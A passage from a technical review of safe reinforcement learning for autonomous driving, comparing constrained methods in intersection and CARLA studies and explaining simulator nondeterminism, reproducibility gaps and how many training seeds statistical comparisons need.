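Leng and colleagues trained cars to turn left, go straight or turn right at an intersection without traffic lights. Their cost function predicts the paths of the car and nearby vehicles, enlarges each vehicle's outline by 20% to 50%, and adds a cost for any predicted overlap. Their method, ARSAC, uses a Lagrange multiplier and also corrects individual actions. If the cost critic's estimate for an action exceeds 0.05, ARSAC adjusts the action in up to 50 small steps to bring the estimate below that limit.

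After training, each method was tested on 500 episodes per manoeuvre. A collision here includes leaving the road, and an episode counts as frozen if the car neither crashes nor arrives within 25 seconds.

| Method | Collisions | Successes | Frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 25.9% | 73.9% | 0.1% |
| PPO with near-miss penalty | 20.9% | 78.9% | 0.3% |
| SAC with near-miss penalty | 13.7% | 84.9% | 1.4% |
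| SAC-Lagrangian | 12.6% | 85.7% | 1.7% |
| ARSAC | 1.6% | 97.9% | 0.5% |

ARSAC leads the baselines by a wide margin, but much of that lead comes from its attention network, which has nothing to do with cost. The network learns how much weight to give each nearby vehicle and does not depend on the order in which the simulator lists them. The baselines use ordinary networks. Leng and colleagues tested the attention network and the cost-related part separately, so their effects on the collision rate can be compared.

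| | Ordinary network | Attention network |
|---|---|---|
| No safety part | 15.2% | 4.3% |
| Safety part | 7.6% | 1.6% |

Using the attention network without a cost limit reduced the collision rate to 4.3%, about a third of SAC-Lagrangian's. With the ordinary network, the safety component also roughly halved collisions. The main comparison would have been fairer if SAC-Lagrangian had used the attention network too.

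SAC with a fixed penalty for near misses had almost the same collision rate as SAC-Lagrangian, with a difference of only 0.2 percentage points on left turns. The base algorithm mattered more, since SAC with the near-miss penalty crashed 7.2 percentage points less often than PPO with the same penalty. CPO works similarly to PPO, so the base algorithm may partly explain its high collision rate, but CPO still crashed more often than PPO with the fixed penalty.

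Two design choices may also affect the results. Every method's reward subtracts 50 for a collision, so the constrained methods penalise collisions both in the reward and through the cost. The cars made five decisions per second in training but ten in testing, which could affect some policies more than others. Leng and colleagues describe five training seeds but mention three runs in the captions to their training curves.

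Li and colleagues used a similar intersection to test their control barrier filter, RUDC. They gave all baselines comparable networks, so attention does not explain their results in the same way. They tested the cars on trips to random destinations in ordinary traffic and on left turns in denser traffic than in training. The table shows results for some of the methods on the trips to random destinations. "Violations" covers collisions and breaches of traffic rules.

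| Method | Violations | Successes | Frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 21.1% | 75.4% | 3.5% |
| Distributional SAC | 14.6% | 80.8% | 4.6% |
| Lagrangian | 12.4% | 74.5% | 13.1% |
| Recovery RL | 15.0% | 43.0% | 42.0% |
| Linear safety layer | 22.5% | 77.3% | 0.2% |
| RUDC, best version | 4.5% | 92.3% | 3.2% |

The Lagrangian method's violation rate was 8.7 percentage points lower than SAC's, but it froze 9.6 points more often, so it reached its destination slightly less often. In the dense left-turn test, violations fell more (from 35.3% to 23.1%) than freezing rose (from 3.3% to 9.4%), so successes rose from 61.3% to 67.8%.

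Distributional SAC learns the full distribution of returns instead of only the average. It has no safety constraint, but its violation rate was only about two percentage points higher than the Lagrangian method's, and it succeeded more often. As with attention, improving the underlying learner gave much of the benefit of adding the constraint.

RUDC combines a distributional critic, training that focuses on the worst quarter of outcomes, and the barrier filter, so its 4.5% violation rate cannot be credited to the filter alone. The filter has one advantage over a cost limit in this setting, because it acts on each decision and relaxes when the policy's uncertainty is low. This may explain why RUDC rarely froze.

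### CRAX: many methods on the same tasks

Tomilin and colleagues did not propose a new algorithm, and their experiment is much larger. They trained PPO and seven methods that use cost on eight tasks, each at three levels of difficulty, giving 24 cases. In three of the tasks, a simple robot in an arena with hazards has to reach goals, push a block or circle a point. The others involve walking under a restriction or reaching with a robot arm.

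A method wins a task if it earns the highest reward among the safe methods, which are those with a cost below 25. The last two columns split the wins by type of task, using the published scores.

| Method | Safe cases | Wins | Navigation wins (9 cases) | Other wins (15 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12% | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| PPO with fixed penalty | 50% | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 96% | 2 | 1 | 1 |
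| PID Lagrangian | 79% | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Sauté | 25% | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| P3O | 71% | 8 | 1 | 7 |
| FOCOPS | 83% | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| CRPO | 58% | 3 | 2 | 1 |

No method dominated the others. PPO-Lagrangian met the cost limit most reliably, but it often gave up a lot of reward. On the middle level of the goal task, it earned a reward of 16.7 with a cost of 7.3, while FOCOPS earned 73.3 with a cost of 24.6. PPO-Lagrangian could have taken far more risk there and still met the limit.

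P3O has the most wins overall with eight, but seven came from walking tasks. FOCOPS won five of the nine navigation cases and almost failed to learn some of the walking tasks. A benchmark with more navigation tasks would have put FOCOPS first. FOCOPS is worth including in a CARLA comparison because driving has more in common with steering around hazards than with keeping a humanoid upright, although driving a car in traffic is still very different from moving a point robot around an arena.

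The safety percentages don't measure how far unsafe cases exceeded the cost limit. PPO-Lagrangian's only unsafe case had a cost of 25.3, and all seven of P3O's were between 25.2 and 29.0, while unconstrained PPO reached 1,245 in one case. P3O's failures might matter very little to an engineer who can set the limit slightly lower to leave a margin.

Some of the wins also mean little. On the hardest version of a task where a six-legged robot must walk without using certain feet, P3O won with a reward of 0.1, while PPO earned 15.6 by violating the constraint. If winning had required a minimum reward, no method would have won that case. Both of PPO's wins came in cases where it stayed below the limit without being trained to, so the constraint did not bind.

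Tuning could have changed the ranking. In a tuning experiment by Tomilin and colleagues on the easiest block-pushing task, FOCOPS earned a reward of 50.3, ahead of P3O at 34.0, PID Lagrangian at 31.4 and PPO-Lagrangian at 25.3. Lowering PPO's clip setting from 0.3 to 0.1 raised the three PPO-based methods to between 81 and 82, above FOCOPS, which doesn't use that setting. Changing PPO-Lagrangian's multiplier step size tenfold had a much smaller effect, with rewards between 24 and 39.

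This result does not prove that FOCOPS is worse at pushing blocks, since changing one of its own settings raised its reward from 52.8 to 71.2 in a separate set of longer runs. The clip experiment used three seeds and 300 million steps, and the reversal was much weaker on the goal task and absent for PPO-Lagrangian on the reaching task. But the main comparison used a clip setting of 0.3, taken from defaults for unconstrained walking robots, so at least one win in that comparison depended on a choice unrelated to safety. The fixed penalty had a weight of 1 in every task and was not part of the tuning experiments, so its 50% safety rate is a poor guide to what a tuned penalty could do.

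When the robots in CRAX had to learn from small images instead of measurements, no method learned a useful policy in five of the eight tasks, even at the easiest level. In the other three, the methods earned less reward and had more trouble staying within the limit. These results suggest that training from CARLA's cameras may also be difficult.

### Which results recur

Because the studies use different costs, the table compares an unconstrained method with a Lagrangian one within each study.

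| Study and task | Violations, no limit | Violations, Lagrangian | Progress, no limit | Progress, Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, CARLA | 0.262 | 0.233 | 1.3% of route | 7.7% of route |
| Leng and colleagues, average of three manoeuvres | 15.2% | 12.6% | 83.3% success | 85.7% success |
| Li and colleagues, random destination | 21.1% | 12.4% | 75.4% success | 74.5% success |
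| Li and colleagues, dense left turn | 35.3% | 23.1% | 61.3% success | 67.8% success |
| Tomilin and colleagues, goal task, easiest | Cost 100.4 | Cost 24.9 | Reward 36.6 | Reward 34.3 |
| Tomilin and colleagues, goal task, hardest | Cost 192.7 | Cost 18.8 | Reward 25.7 | Reward 7.0 |

The Lagrangian methods had fewer violations in every row. PPO-Lagrangian had a lower cost than PPO in 23 of the 24 CRAX cases, and the exception was a task where PPO was already within the limit. The CARLA evidence is the weakest because PPO-Lagrangian's multiplier barely moved and the collision rates are hard to interpret. The evidence that a cost limit reduces violations therefore comes mainly from simpler simulators.

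The loss of progress is less consistent. It was severe in the hardest CRAX tasks, took the form of freezing in one intersection study, and was negligible in the other. Different limits could explain much of this variation, since a strict limit leaves the policy fewer ways to earn reward.

In three of the studies, changes unrelated to the constraint (the attention network, the distributional critic and the PPO clip setting) had effects about as large as, or larger than, switching to a different constrained method.

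Action filters have a mixed record. PPO-Mask had the highest collision rate in the CARLA study, and the linear safety layer did slightly worse than plain SAC in Highway-Env. SafeRL-Kit's comparison in MetaDrive also found high costs for a safety layer and for Recovery RL. Yet ARSAC and RUDC, which also correct actions, each had the fewest violations in their own study. Li and colleagues attribute the safety layer's poor results to its linear approximation, which would explain why filters with better predictions do well. The difference may also arise because researchers put more work into their own filter than into the ones they compare it with.

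In all four driving studies, the proposed method came first on its main measure, while CRAX, which proposed no method, found no overall winner. The driving results could still be correct, since researchers tend to publish methods that work on the task they had in mind. But the studies rarely share more than one or two baselines, so they don't provide a common ranking of CPO, FOCOPS, P3O and PPO-Lagrangian for driving. CPO appears in only one of the four studies, and FOCOPS and P3O appear in none.

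## Where run-to-run differences come from

In the CARLA study of PPO-LTL, plain PPO had an average collision rate of 0.262, with a standard deviation of 0.115. Differences between runs of the same method can come from training, evaluation, or the simulator.

| Source | What varies | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Initial weights, actions tried, traffic met while learning | Train several policies and test each on many drives |
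| Evaluation | Routes, weather, traffic, actions sampled by the policy | Test one policy under many traffic seeds |
| Simulator | Results from identical inputs | Repeat one drive with the same seed and the same commands |

Most published results mix these sources. Klingner and colleagues tested CARLA's rule-based expert three times on the same ten long routes, and its driving score averaged 46.8 with a standard deviation of 7.2. The expert is a fixed program, so training played no part in this spread. They also trained one network twice with different seeds, and the final checkpoints scored 26.3 and 17.5. Repeated tests of a single learned policy had standard deviations of about 3 to 5 points, so a gap of 9 points between two policies could come from training, testing or both.

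Variation in the simulator also affects training. If one early collision goes differently, the learner receives different data, which changes its next update and where it drives afterwards. Repeating a CARLA training run with the same seed may therefore produce a different policy.

### How far identical runs drift apart

In *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification*, Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues (2021) measured the variation that comes from the simulator itself. Cars and pedestrians at a T-junction followed fixed waypoints, with no learned policy, and CARLA 0.9.6 ran in synchronous mode with a fixed time step of 0.05 seconds. The team repeated each of six scenarios 1,000 times while other software put a load of up to 95% on the processor and graphics card.

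For each scenario, the table gives the largest standard deviation of any road user's position at any one moment, calculated across the repeats. The last column leaves out runs with a load above 75% and everything after a collision.

| Scenario | All data | Load up to 75%, before any collision |
|---|---|---|
| Two cars, no collision | 3 cm | 0.70 cm |
| Two cars collide | 31 cm | 0.98 cm |
| Two cars and a pedestrian, no collision | 7 cm | 0.05 cm |
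| A car hits a pedestrian, second car nearby | 59 cm | Under 0.01 cm |
| Two pedestrians, with or without a collision | Under 0.01 cm | Under 0.01 cm |

Chance and colleagues set a tolerance of 1 cm, and the scenarios with cars met it only under both restrictions. Positions varied by more than 1 cm at every load after a collision involving a car, but only at loads above 75% when there was no collision. Since 59 cm is a standard deviation, some runs must have differed by more than that.

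A collision can also affect cars that were not part of it. In the scenario where a car hits a pedestrian, the second car's position began to vary between runs about five seconds after the impact. A crash between two scripted cars could therefore change what happens to the ego vehicle later in the same drive.

Large deviations can be rare enough to miss. In initial testing, 997 of 1,000 runs were practically identical and three deviated by more than about 10 cm. At that rate, someone who repeated the drive 100 times would have a 74% chance of seeing no large deviation and might conclude that the simulator was deterministic.

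### What causes the drift

Chance and colleagues argue that rounding, which is often suspected of causing run-to-run differences, does not cause them on its own, and that something must be changing the order of operations. Computers store decimal numbers with limited precision, so adding 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 in a different order can change the last digit of the result. But the same program on the same hardware makes the same rounding error every time if it does the operations in the same order.

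Scheduling can cause differences between runs. A game engine splits its work into threads, and the operating system decides which thread runs next. On a busy machine, other programs interrupt the simulator at different moments in each run, which can also reduce the number of physics updates in a cycle. Giving the simulator a higher priority considerably reduced variation at 75% load, but not to the level of a machine with no added load. The team suspects scheduling is a major cause but could not control it well enough to prove this.

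The other candidates explained less:

- **Memory access.** Fixing the simulator and the test script to single processor cores reduced variation by only 2%.
- **Memory faults.** Tests of the system and graphics memory found no errors.
- **Pathfinding.** Pedestrians find their way with the A* search algorithm, which can break ties between equally good options arbitrarily. The pedestrian-only scenarios were almost perfectly repeatable, so this had no visible effect there.
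- **Engine settings.** In an earlier test of Unreal Engine, options such as "Enable Enhanced Determinism" made no significant difference.

These results come from one computer and an old version of CARLA, so the 75% threshold may not apply elsewhere. Chance and colleagues recommend that experimenters find their own threshold by repeating scripted drives at several loads and recording the largest deviation instead of the average.

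Researchers usually run many simulators at once, so machine load can differ between the methods they compare. If PPO's test drives run on an idle machine and PPO-Lagrangian's run beside other jobs, the simulator may behave differently for the two methods. Mixing both methods' drives on the same machines avoids this problem.

### What the deterministic settings cover

Since version 0.9.6, CARLA has added controls to reduce differences between runs. Version 0.9.11 introduced a deterministic mode for Traffic Manager, which is meant to produce exactly the same traffic each time a script runs under the same conditions (CARLA, 2020). Version 0.9.13 also changed how the simulator loads parts of some maps to make runs more repeatable.

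According to CARLA's *Synchrony and time-step*, the server runs asynchronously by default. The example code in CARLA's *Traffic manager* changes four settings to make traffic repeatable:

1. Turn on synchronous mode for the simulated world.
2. Fix the time step, for example at 0.05 seconds.
3. Turn on synchronous mode for Traffic Manager as well.
4. Give Traffic Manager a seed.

The time step should not exceed 0.1 seconds. According to an older edition of CARLA's *Synchrony and time-step*, the physics engine cannot keep up with longer steps.

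Two policies run with the same traffic seed start in the same traffic. The traffic is only guaranteed to stay identical under "the same conditions", which include how the ego vehicle drives. If one policy brakes at a junction and another doesn't, the cars behind them have to react differently, and the two drives may have little traffic in common from then on.

Traffic Manager's seed also doesn't control pedestrians. Foster and colleagues found that pedestrians move at random even under the same seed. They also point out that CARLA cannot create a pedestrian whose starting point is occupied. CARLA doesn't record how many pedestrians it created, so two drives with the same configuration can have different numbers of them. The test program should count the pedestrians after each drive starts and log the number.

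Fixing the traffic seed does not guarantee a reproducible run. Bulat and colleagues ran one scenario five times with the same traffic seed, including two runs from a byte-identical command, and got two different outcomes, with driving scores of 53.7 and 32.2. The runs matched exactly until a collision, when the physics diverged, as in the 2021 measurements. Bulat and colleagues therefore treat every run as an independent sample, even when the seeds match.

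The settings are still worth using. They remove avoidable variation before the first collision and make it easier to replay a failure while debugging.

### Why centimetres matter for collision and lane counts

Collisions and lane crossings have sharp thresholds, so a tiny change in position can change the count. The car in the earlier lane example touches the line when 0.85 metres off centre. If a policy takes a bend 0.80 metres off centre, the margin is 5 cm. If the car's position varies with a standard deviation of 3 cm and follows a normal distribution, about 5% of otherwise identical drives cross the line. With a standard deviation of 0.7 cm, practically none do.

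A few extra crossings barely change the average over hundreds of drives. They matter more when each policy drives each route only once, or when a limit allows almost no violations.

Differences after a collision are larger and can affect the score directly. In the example from Bulat and colleagues, the lower driving score is almost exactly 0.6 times the higher one. The older scoring formula multiplies the score by 0.6 for each vehicle collision, so the lower-scoring run probably had one more vehicle collision. A cost that counts every frame of contact could vary even more, because it depends on how the car bounces or scrapes after the impact.

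Chance and colleagues recommend ending a test at the first collision. This works for measuring the probability of crashing on a route, and for costs in tasks where a collision ends the episode, but not for the driving score, which covers the whole route. When the drive continues after a collision, the cost up to the first collision should be more repeatable than the cost of the whole drive, which is another reason to report it separately.

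### Scores that other researchers could not reproduce

Some differences between published and repeated results are too large to be due to chance. In 2023, Jaeger and colleagues submitted the released code of four leading driving systems to the CARLA Leaderboard, then at version 1.0. All four were trained by imitation learning.

| System | Reported driving score | Reproduced driving score |
|---|---|---|
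| Interfuser | 76 | 34 |
| TCP | 70 | 48 |
| LAV | 62 | 25 |
| TransFuser | 61 | 55 |

Each submission drove ten secret routes in two kinds of weather, with five repeats, for a total of 100 drives. According to Jaeger and colleagues, only TransFuser's gap was within the range they would expect from training and evaluation variance. Interfuser's gap on the Leaderboard was 42 points, while three evaluations of its released model on the public Longest6 routes had a standard deviation of 6 points.

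LAV's low score was partly due to a software failure. The program ran out of graphics memory after route 53, and the Leaderboard gives zero to any route on which the software crashes, without reporting an error. If the first 53 routes earned all the points, they averaged about 47, still well below 62.

Jaeger and colleagues suspect that factors the papers did not emphasise contributed to the Interfuser and TCP scores, since released code and models can differ from those behind a reported score. More training seeds would not reveal such a difference, because every seed would share it. Researchers can guard against this only by saving the exact code, settings and trained policies behind each reported number.

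The secret routes also made the gaps hard to investigate. Two versions of TF++ scored 53 and 62 on the Leaderboard but 69 and 70 on Longest6, and the team could not explain why. Repeating an evaluation was slow because a submission waited up to three weeks and then took more than four days to evaluate.

### Why more test drives do not replace more training runs

A simple model separates the variation between policies from the variation between drives. Let $Y_{se}$ be the result of drive $e$ with the policy from training seed $s$:

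$$Y_{se} = \mu + a_s + b_{se}$$

Here $\mu$ is the method's true average, $a_s$ is how far policy $s$ lies above or below it, and $b_{se}$ is the luck of a single drive, including the simulator's own variation. The policies' true averages have a standard deviation of $\sigma_T$, and drives with the same policy have a standard deviation of $\sigma_E$. If an experimenter trains $S$ policies and tests each on $E$ independent drives, the variance of the overall mean is

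$$\text{Var}(\bar{Y}) = \frac{\sigma_T^2}{S} + \frac{\sigma_E^2}{SE}$$

The number of drives $E$ appears only in the second term. Once that term is small, more drives barely reduce the total, because the first term depends only on the number of trained policies.

For a collision rate, plausible values are $\sigma_T = 0.11$ and $\sigma_E = 0.35$. The value of $\sigma_T$ is close to the spread of PPO in the PPO-LTL study. The value of $\sigma_E$ is the standard deviation of a yes-or-no outcome with a 14% chance of a collision, since $\sqrt{0.14 \times 0.86} \approx 0.35$. The square root of the variance is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured mean and the true mean.

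| Training seeds | Drives per policy | Total drives | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 300 | 0.0666 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 0.0638 |
| 3 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 0.0635 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 0.0365 |

Running ten times as many drives reduces the standard error by only 4%. Increasing the number of seeds from three to ten reduces it by 45% and uses a third as many drives as the second row.

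Training runs are expensive, so there is a sensible balance. If training one policy costs $c_T$ and one test drive costs $c_E$, the number of drives per policy that gives the most precision for a fixed budget is

$$E^* = \frac{\sigma_E}{\sigma_T}\sqrt{\frac{c_T}{c_E}}$$

Training for 10 million steps takes roughly 22 hours, and driving a Longest6 v2 route takes roughly 5.5 minutes. With those times, about 50 drives per policy achieves a given precision with the least computing. Using 1,000 drives per policy would take about 3.6 times as much computing for the same precision.

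The two standard deviations have to be estimated from pilot runs. The standard deviation of the individual policies' averages overestimates $\sigma_T$, because those averages also vary by chance in the test drives. It equals $\sqrt{\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_E^2/E}$, which in this example is 0.156 with ten drives per policy, although the true $\sigma_T$ is 0.11. Subtracting $\sigma_E^2/E$ from the measured variance corrects this.

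The spread between training seeds also depends on where the policies are tested. Jaeger and colleagues trained TF++ with three seeds and evaluated each policy three times in Towns 2 and 5. The driving score was 70 with a standard deviation of 6 between seeds when those towns were excluded from training, and 90 with a standard deviation of 1 when they were included. Three seeds give only a rough estimate of either spread, but the result suggests that testing in an unfamiliar town may require more training runs.

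The formula treats the test drives as independent samples of the relevant driving conditions. Driving ten routes ten times each covers fewer conditions than driving 100 routes once each, and one unusually hard junction affects all ten drives on its route. It also affects every policy, so more training seeds do not average it out. If every method drives the same routes, part of the effect cancels when the methods are compared, but the absolute collision rate may still be wrong for other roads.

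More driving is the right choice in one case, when a company wants to know whether a particular policy is safe. The company has no reason to train other policies, since it isn't evaluating the method.

### What zero collisions can establish

A policy that finishes its test without a collision may still crash fairly often. If the true probability of a collision is $p$ per drive, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent drives is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

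$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Drives without a collision | 95% upper bound on the collision rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 149 | 2.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

After $n$ clean drives, meaning drives without a collision, the 95% upper confidence bound on the collision rate is about $3/n$ if $n$ is more than about 30. A policy that crashes on one route in eight could still complete twenty clean drives. If a collision ends the episode, showing that a policy meets a limit of 0.02 collisions per episode takes about 150 clean drives. A limit of 0.01 takes about 300, or about 470 drives if one of them ends in a collision.

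The same calculation works per kilometre. One pass over Longest6 v2 covers about 54 km, so a pass without pedestrian collisions only puts an upper limit of about 0.055 per kilometre on their rate. PlanT 2.0's measured rate on that benchmark was 0.03, and a planner with that rate would have a 20% chance of completing a pass without hitting a pedestrian. A single pass is therefore too short to distinguish a planner that never hits pedestrians from one that hits them regularly.

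It also matters whether the drives are independent. Three hundred repeats of one quiet route are weak evidence of how a policy handles a busy junction. If the 300 drives come from three policies, they bound only the average collision rate of those three, and a fourth training run could still produce a policy that drives much worse.

The bound also applies to training seeds. Suppose an experimenter trains three policies, tests each one thoroughly and finds that all three meet the cost limit. With $n = 3$, the upper bound on the share of training runs that would fail is 63%. The bound falls to 26% if ten out of ten policies meet the limit, and to 5% if 59 out of 59 do.

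## Deciding whether a difference on a few seeds is real

The main safety claim for PPO-LTL in CARLA is that its collision rate is 45% below PPO's. Zhang and colleagues report 0.143 ± 0.110 for PPO-LTL-A, the version with the stricter cost limit, and 0.262 ± 0.115 for PPO, each from three training seeds. Even if these rates are correct, two equally safe methods could differ this much by chance, and a statistical test estimates how often that would happen.

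### What the plus-minus can mean

The number after a plus-minus sign is usually one of three quantities. The standard deviation measures how far individual seeds typically lie from their average. For $n$ seeds with results $x_i$ and mean $\bar{x}$, it is

$$s = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2}{n-1}}$$

The standard error of an average over $n$ seeds is $s/\sqrt{n}$. Extra seeds shrink it but not the standard deviation.

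A 95% confidence interval is the range $\bar{x} \pm t^* s/\sqrt{n}$. If many teams repeated the experiment and calculated this range, about 95% of their ranges would contain the true average. The multiplier $t^*$ is 12.7 for two seeds, 4.3 for three, 2.8 for five and 2.1 for twenty. It is larger with fewer seeds because $s$ is then a poorer estimate of the true standard deviation.

The PPO-LTL paper doesn't define its ± values, and the result of a significance test depends on what they mean. The table compares PPO-LTL-A with PPO under four possible meanings. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two methods had the same true average. By convention, researchers call a difference significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

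| Meaning of ± | t | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 1.3 | 0.27 |
| Standard error | 0.7 | 0.50 |
| Half of a 95% interval, with multiplier 4.3 | 3.2 | 0.03 |
| Half of a 95% interval, with multiplier 1.96 | 1.5 | 0.22 |

The difference is significant under only one reading of the plus-minus. The calculations below assume that it is a standard deviation. Some software computes the standard deviation by dividing by $n$ instead of $n-1$ by default, which makes it 18% too small with three seeds. Reporting the result of every seed would remove both ambiguities.

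### Welch's t-test

Welch's t-test compares the averages of two methods without assuming that their results are equally spread out. It divides the difference by its standard error:

$$t = \frac{\bar{x}_1 - \bar{x}_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2/n_1 + s_2^2/n_2}}$$

For the collision rates, the difference is 0.119 and its standard error is 0.092, so $t$ is about 1.3. The p-value also depends on the degrees of freedom, which describe how well the data pin down the spread:

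$$\nu \approx \frac{\left(s_1^2/n_1 + s_2^2/n_2\right)^2}{\dfrac{(s_1^2/n_1)^2}{n_1-1} + \dfrac{(s_2^2/n_2)^2}{n_2-1}}$$

This gives about 4 degrees of freedom and a p-value of 0.27. The 95% interval for the reduction in the collision rate runs from −0.14 to 0.37, so the data are compatible with PPO-LTL-A nearly eliminating collisions and also with it causing about 50% more than PPO. The experiment does not establish the 45% reduction, nor does it show that the methods are equally safe.

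With this much spread and three seeds per method, a difference in collision rate has to exceed 0.255 to be significant. PPO's rate is only 0.262, so PPO-LTL-A would have had to avoid almost every collision to pass the test.

A difference can pass the test by chance. *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) compared two groups of five seeds on Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot. Both groups used the same implementation of DDPG, a standard reinforcement learning method, yet Welch's test gave a p-value of 0.031. At a threshold of 0.05, one in twenty comparisons between identical algorithms gives such a false positive, even when all the test's assumptions hold.

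### How many seeds would have been enough

Power is the probability that a test detects a true difference of a given size. Researchers commonly aim for 80%. If PPO-LTL-A truly lowered the collision rate by 0.119, an experiment with three seeds per method would have detected it only about 17% of the time.

For two methods with standard deviation $\sigma$ and a true difference $\Delta$, the number of seeds per method needed for 80% power is roughly

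$$n \approx \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2} \approx \frac{15.7\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

With $\sigma = 0.1125$ and $\Delta = 0.119$, the formula gives 14 seeds per method, and a correction for small samples raises this to about 15. Detecting half that difference takes nearly 60 seeds per method, because $\Delta$ is squared. *What Broke &amp; Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning in the post-training of AI models, uses the same formula. With a standard deviation of 0.05 between runs, detecting a gain of five percentage points takes 16 seeds per method, and detecting a gain of two points takes 99.

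Colas and colleagues give an example of a real difference that a small experiment missed. They compared two versions of DDPG that explore in different ways. With five seeds each, Welch's test gave a p-value of 0.1, and they calculated a 51% chance of missing a difference of the size they had observed. Ten seeds would reduce this chance to 19%, so they ran ten and got a p-value of 0.0037.

The calculation depends on the estimate of $\sigma$, which is unreliable with only three seeds. If results follow a normal distribution, the sample standard deviation from three seeds is less than half the true value 22% of the time. In one example from Colas and colleagues, the correct standard deviation gave a requirement of 17 seeds per method, but an unlucky five-seed pilot would have given seven. For PPO-LTL, the estimate of 15 seeds would rise to about 46 if the true standard deviation were 0.20.

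Advice on the size of a pilot varies. Colas and colleagues recommend at least 20 runs of each algorithm and then more seeds than the formula prescribes. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) suggests about ten runs and recommends setting $\Delta$ to the smallest improvement researchers would care about. This is better than using the difference from the pilot, which is noisy and, if it attracted attention, probably an overestimate.

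### Six baselines and the Bonferroni correction

Route completion is the stronger result for PPO-LTL. PPO-LTL-B, which has the looser cost limit, completed 23.6% of the route (standard deviation 3.7 percentage points). The table compares this figure with each baseline's using Welch's test.

| Baseline | Route completion | t | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Mask | 1.0% ± 1.2 | 10.1 | 0.005 |
| PPO-Shielding | 7.2% ± 3.6 | 5.5 | 0.005 |
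| TIRL-SAC | 2.7% ± 1.1 | 9.4 | 0.006 |
| PPO | 1.3% ± 0.8 | 10.2 | 0.007 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 7.7% ± 5.1 | 4.4 | 0.015 |
| TIRL-PPO | 8.3% ± 11.1 | 2.3 | 0.13 |

The difference from PPO-Lagrangian is 15.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 5 to 26, so this comparison is significant on its own. But each extra test adds a chance of a false positive. If the methods didn't differ, six independent tests would produce at least one significant result 26% of the time.

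The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, so for six baselines the threshold becomes $0.05/6 \approx 0.0083$. PPO-LTL-B still beats four baselines at this threshold, but its difference from PPO-Lagrangian is no longer significant. Its difference from TIRL-PPO, the best baseline on this measure, is not significant even without the correction. These tests therefore do not establish the claim that PPO-LTL-B completes nearly three times as much of the route as the best baseline.

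Holm's correction is less strict but gives the same protection against false positives. It sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/6, the next with 0.05/5 and so on, stopping at the first failure. PPO-Lagrangian's 0.015 only has to be below 0.05/2, so it passes. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a study of language models, applied Holm's correction separately within seven families of related tests.

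The choice of family, meaning the set of comparisons corrected together, matters more here than the choice of correction. The paper compares two versions of PPO-LTL with six baselines and draws its main conclusions from two measures, which makes 24 comparisons. Under both corrections, the smallest p-value must then be below 0.0021 for any difference to count as significant, and none of the 24 p-values is that low. A team could avoid a dispute over the family by naming one main comparison and one main measure before training.

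### Bootstrap and permutation tests

The t-test assumes that the average result across seeds is roughly normally distributed. This is hard to check with three seeds, so researchers often use methods that do not assume a normal distribution, but these also have problems with so few seeds.

A bootstrap interval treats the observed seeds as the whole population. The program draws $n$ results from them with replacement, averages them, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of these averages form the interval. To compare two methods, the program resamples each method's results and records the difference between the two averages each time.

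Resampling three seeds with replacement gives 27 equally likely draws. One of them (3.7%) consists of the lowest result three times, and another consists of the highest three times. Both shares exceed the 2.5% that a 95% interval cuts off at each end, so the supposed 95% interval runs from the lowest result to the highest. If the results come from a symmetric distribution, all three fall on the same side of the true average a quarter of the time, and the interval then misses it.

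Colas and colleagues found the same weakness with real training runs. They repeatedly split the results of one algorithm into two groups and tested for a difference between them, so any difference the test detected was a false positive. With fewer than ten seeds per group, the bootstrap test had a false positive rate of around 10% instead of 5%, while Welch's test stayed closer to 5%. In 2018 they advised against bootstrap tests with fewer than 20 seeds. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2019) raised the minimum to 50 after tests on more kinds of distribution.

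A permutation test shuffles the method labels and counts how often the shuffled difference is at least as large as the observed one. With three seeds per method, the labels can be assigned in 20 ways. Even if every seed of one method beats every seed of the other, the two-sided p-value is 2/20, or 0.10, so the test cannot find a difference significant at the 0.05 level. With five seeds per method, the smallest possible p-value is 0.008.

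### The CRAX experiment with 20 seeds

Tomilin and colleagues measured how the width of the confidence interval changes with the number of seeds. They trained every method in CRAX with 20 seeds on the easiest level of each task. For 2, 3, 5, 10 and 20 seeds, they calculated half the width of the 95% confidence interval as a percentage of the average score, then averaged these percentages over methods, tasks, and both reward and cost.

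| Seeds | Average half-width of the 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 2 | 90% of the mean |
| 3 | 40% |
| 5 | 22% |

Beyond five seeds, the intervals narrowed slowly. Tomilin and colleagues chose ten seeds for their main experiments, which gave a half-width of about 5% on the easiest tasks and 30% on the hardest. With three seeds, the confidence bands of the methods overlapped for most of training, and the ranking of the methods was unclear.

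On two tasks, reaching with a robot arm and pushing a block, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20. The first three runs happened to give similar results, and the next 17 gave different ones. The experimenters could not have known this from the first three runs alone. A small plus-minus from three seeds, such as PPO-LTL-B's 3.7 percentage points, could be the same kind of coincidence.

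### Why the recommended numbers differ

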